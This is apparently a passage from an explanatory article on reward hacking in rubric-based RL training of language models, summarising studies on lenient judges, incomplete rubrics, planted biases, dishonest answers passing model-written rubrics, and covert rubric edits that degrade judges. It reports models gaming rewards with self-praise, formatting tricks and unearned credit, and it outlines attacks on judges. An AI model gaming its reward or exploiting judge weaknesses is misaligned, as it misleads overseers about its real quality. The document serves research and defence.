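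The problem is worse when many questions share the same criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which satisfies "well-organized" on every question, whatever the content.

### Judges that credit unmet criteria

Reward hacking under a rubric can occur because the judge credits criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important, so that even a perfect judge rewards the wrong answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, measured the two causes separately.

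Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and code computed the reward from a judge's yes/no verdicts. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the verdicts but was not used in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

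| Training judge | Agreement with panel (medicine, science) | New credits rejected, medicine | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83%, 76% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92%, 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the model was mostly learning to earn credit it didn't deserve. This wasn't visible in the training reward, which kept rising after the panel's score had leveled off. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern when trained against the weak judge on the medical questions.

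The figures are conservative in one way, because a credit counted as wrong only if the whole panel rejected it. But the panel is also made up of models, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

They also sorted 53,447 wrongly awarded credits by cause. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer did not state, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. An operator can prevent many mistakes of the first kind by splitting criteria with several parts, such as "states the dose and the maximum per day", into separate questions. It is unknown whether judging each criterion in a separate call would prevent other mistakes, because every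 judge in the study answered all the criteria in one call.

### Rubrics that leave out what matters

The other problem remained even with the stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained with that judge against the original model. The panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when it didn't. So the preference reversed on at least 64% of questions, although the same three models were judging.

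Ratings on a 1-to-7 scale without the rubric suggest why. The trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but lower on everything else: 0.85 points for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall. A general preference for brevity probably doesn't explain the lower scores, since language models often favor long answers, but asking the panel to rate conciseness may have made it stricter about length.

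In the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that an answer can satisfy by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Another 8.6% went to criteria that require the judge to check that a claim is true or that something is absent. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer might mislead or ramble. During training, the share of the first kind that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, which adds about 13.4 points to a score out of 100. The share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%, which subtracts about 0.2 points.

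Raising the weight of the existing prohibitions might not have helped much. If the prohibitions and the "include this" criteria had each carried half the weight, the same answers would still have gained about 6 points, because the share of "include this" criteria they met rose by 14.9 percentage points while the share of prohibitions they met fell by only 2. A model trained under those weights might have behaved differently. But scores on the existing prohibitions barely reflected the decline that the panel saw, which suggests that the main problem was missing criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues present their explanation as a correlation because they didn't train on altered rubrics.

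Limiting the length of answers is not an obvious fix either. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one trained model's reply told the user to call 911 only after 2,165 characters, but making answers shorter recovered almost none of the quality lost in that experiment.

### Planting a bias to watch a model find it

In ordinary training nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has, so it is hard to tell when a model starts exploiting one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL that plants a known bias. One judge scores the answer against a rubric. Another looks only for a chosen feature, and the reward is

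rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not).

The features were particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise in the answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, one on instruction following and one on health. They considered hacking to have started once the reward had clearly separated from the rubric score and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

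| Dataset and rewarded feature | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions, format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Health, particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Health, blessings | 68 | 1.02 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in good answers. Within each dataset, the model found a trick sooner when the trick tended to accompany good answers, probably because training on the real task made the trick more frequent anyway. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule. No hacking appeared in the two remaining runs (blessings in the instruction dataset and formatting in the health dataset).

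Hacking also damaged the model's real ability. After training with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without a bonus and 42.8 before any training. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 affected how soon the model found a trick, but hardly affected how fast the trick spread afterward. This is consistent with how GRPO calculates an answer's advantage, by comparing it with the rest of its group.

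Wang, Hao and colleagues then tested whether an AI agent could spot the start of hacking from the answers, rubrics and visible scores alone. Their best agent compared early and late answers, and its estimates for the six runs were off by 120 steps in total. Monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six, since a single answer with a few odd phrases may look normal. Hacking occurred in all six runs, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

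### Rubrics written by models

Developers often have a language model write the rubrics, because training can require thousands of them. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such rubrics reward honesty when a question has no supportable answer. The researchers collected 169 tasks, each with a few documents and a question that the documents can't settle. For each task, they also wrote a list, hidden from the rubric writer, of claims that an honest answer may and may not make.

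One task required a single percentage for the chance that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents reported no trials on preventing infection and very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit for "0.0%" on prevention, treating the lack of trials as proof that the drug never works. An answer of 0.0% scored 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents support no percentage scored 36.

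To find such failures, Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote an attacking answer meant to score as high as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded this answer and an honest one against the rubric, and Opus 5 checked the attacking answer against the hidden list. A rubric failed if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. On 150 tasks, failure rates for rubrics written by eleven models ranged from 8% (Opus 5) to 26% (GPT-5.4-mini). On 45 hard tasks the range was 36% to 98%, but Qin and colleagues had chosen those tasks because at least two of three reference models had already failed on them. Rubrics based on the hidden lists never failed on the hard tasks, so the judge could apply a good rubric when it had one.

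Asking the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly. On the hard tasks, Opus 5's failures fell from 36% to 22% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 67% to 49%.

The rates depend heavily on which model checks for dishonesty. When Qin and colleagues kept the same set of 45 rubrics, attacks and scores and changed only the checker, the failure rate was 33.3% with Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can easily verify the ivermectin case, so the flaw is real, but 8% is not a reliable estimate of the best rubric writer's true failure rate.

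### Dropping criteria at random

In one countermeasure, Rubric Dropout, code ignores a random selection of criteria at each training step, typically 30% to 50%, and computes the reward from the rest. All answers to the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns points only some of the time, while a generally better answer still tends to score higher.

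Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stricter outside check. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model on questions from a different source.

| Training | Medicine: peak | Medicine: late average | Science: peak | Science: late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
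| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with all criteria in use and 16.4 with half dropped. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered what mattered. In a separate test on chat questions, *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that 50% dropout raised the late average from 67.4 to 69.5.

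Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria describe clear organization in different words and each is dropped independently half the time, all three are absent only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises that to 50%, and this further improved results at every model size.

Stopping at the right moment would have helped more than dropout. The science model trained on all criteria reached 67.5 at its peak, ten points above the late average with dropout. But finding the peak requires an outside check, and Yang, Guo and colleagues say theirs costs 20 times as much as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns the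 rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

Dropout suits training better than it suits a single decision about a person. If a funder has 20 equally weighted criteria and randomly ignores ten, each false "yes" on the remaining criteria is worth 10 points out of 100 instead of 5, and an honest applicant may lose credit for their best work by chance.

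### Attacking a rubric before using it

A developer can also look for holes in a rubric in advance. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion. A separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious defect. Another model then revises the rubric to catch the defect, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, a rubric about the capital of France checked only for "Paris", so an answer that put Paris in Asia got full marks until the revision added a check on the continent.

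The researchers measured rubric quality by how often each method's rubrics gave the better of two known answers the higher score. RubricArmor's did so 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival and 70.1% for rubrics written in one go. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects instead of producing real bad answers. Models trained on RubricArmor's rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

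These results show that the rubrics improved, but are only indirect evidence about reward hacking, because the researchers didn't run new attacks on the finished rubrics or track wrongly awarded credit during training. In *PReMISE*, an Amazon study, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) measured resistance more directly by having a model write answers that would score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose. Before repairs, 46.4% of these answers fooled the judge, and afterward 36.0% did. The repairs included explicit instructions on what not to reward and limits on the score when something essential was missing. It is therefore worth attacking and repairing a rubric before using it, but more than a third of the attacks still worked after the repairs.

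Roy and colleagues also found that agreement between judges is a poor sign of safety. Several judges may all accept the same loophole.

### Adding a whole verdict as a check

The reversal in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment suggests that asking a judge for an overall opinion without the rubric could be another safeguard. Xia and colleagues tested a version of this in training. As a chat model's total rubric score rose, its scores on conciseness criteria fell, because the more numerous other criteria outweighed them. They then added a reward from a preference model, which gives one number for an answer's overall quality.

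| Reward used to train Qwen3-4B | Late average on a chat benchmark |
|---|---|
| Rubric only | 67.4 |
| Preference model only | 77.1 |
| Sum of the two | 78.1 |
| Combination that removes their overlap | 79.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the preference model's verdict on the whole answer, and the rubric added between 1 and 2.5 points. The benchmark favors this result because it also judges whole answers. Also, nobody was attacking the preference model. If a contest added a verdict on the whole answer to the computed score, an injection could raise both.

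It is safer to let the judge's overall verdict count only against a submission, by sending it to a person when the verdict is well below the computed score. During training, a developer can compare the verdict with the computed score on a sample of answers every few hundred steps. A sample of a few dozen would make a reversal on 64% of questions, as in the medical experiment, obvious.

### Changing the rubric instead of the answer

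Everything so far assumes that the rubric is what its owner intended. Someone with access to it could alter the results without changing any submissions. In the garden example, applications without land permission are capped at 60, and the pass mark is 70. Changing one digit to raise the cap to 70 would let those applications pass, making the permission requirement useless.

Changes in a rubric's wording are harder to spot. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) searched for edits that would make a judge worse on one kind of material while its results on a standard benchmark stayed normal. Their program asked an editing model to improve the rubric by fixing two sets of cases. One set contained the judge's real mistakes on the benchmark, and the other contained correct verdicts on the target material, falsely labeled as mistakes. The program then kept the versions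 that passed the benchmark and did the most damage on the target material.

When Qwen3-14B judged which of two responses was less harmful, the worst rubric edit cut its accuracy on the target material from 82.6% to 54.7%, little better than guessing. Its accuracy on the benchmark rose from 68.6% to 70.6%. For helpfulness, accuracy on the target material fell by up to 9.5 points. The same edited rubrics also misled Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In blind comparisons, people tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals, so proofreading may not catch the change.

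Common safeguards helped unevenly. A majority vote of three judges reduced the 27.9-point loss only to 25.7. Requiring the rubric to pass another benchmark cut the 9.5-point loss to 4.3 but did not change the 27.9-point loss. Rubrics edited in good faith, only to do well on the helpfulness benchmark, also lost 1.5 points on the target.

The judges in this experiment read a prose rubric and gave one overall preference, which leaves much room for shifts in emphasis. If the rubric is instead a set of yes/no questions with weights in code, an editor has to change a particular question or number, and anyone who compares versions can see which. To make sure somebody does, an operator should keep the criteria, weights and scoring code under version control, require a second person to approve changes, and log the version with every score. The operator should also test each new version, before it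 takes effect, on past submissions with trusted human verdicts. These submissions should be drawn from the material the new version will judge and hidden from whoever edits the rubric. A hundred of them would reveal a 28-point loss, but detecting a 10-point loss could take about 400.

If a funder has already decided grants using an altered rubric, it can use the log to find which applications to score again. Training is harder to undo. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, points out that replacing the rubric doesn't reverse what a model has already learned from it. Models that Ding and colleagues trained on the altered judgments lost most comparisons with models trained on the original ones.

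### Publishing the criteria or keeping them secret

Applicants have a strong claim to know how they will be judged. A gardener who isn't told that composting counts may leave it out of the application and lose 5 points, while one who has hired an experienced consultant will mention it. Without knowing the criteria, people also can't contest a decision properly, and outsiders can't point out a bad criterion.

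The argument for keeping a rubric secret is that a cheat who reads it can see which answers to change. The attackers in both *ImpossibleRubrics* and *PReMISE* read the rubric first. Neither study measured how much worse they would have done without it, so the benefit of secrecy is uncertain. The benefit is certainly limited against anyone who can get many scores. In Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs, the model saw only the question but still learned from the reward what the judge would credit.

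An operator can publish the criteria, weights and caps while withholding details that would mainly help someone cheat, such as the judge's exact prompt, the model answers and which cases will be audited. Limiting resubmissions matters more than hiding the rubric, because authors can learn from each new score what the judge rewards. Applicants can still receive every verdict and the reasons for it once the decision is final.

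The harm from publishing a criterion also depends on what the criterion is. The charity loses nothing by announcing that it checks the city's records for permission to use the land, because the only way to satisfy that check is to get permission. But announcing that an upkeep plan earns 10 points will bring in many plans that nobody means to follow. Keeping that criterion secret would delay the problem for a round or two, until applicants compared their results. Asking for a signed commitment from a named person, and calling some of those people, would make the points harder to earn without a real plan.
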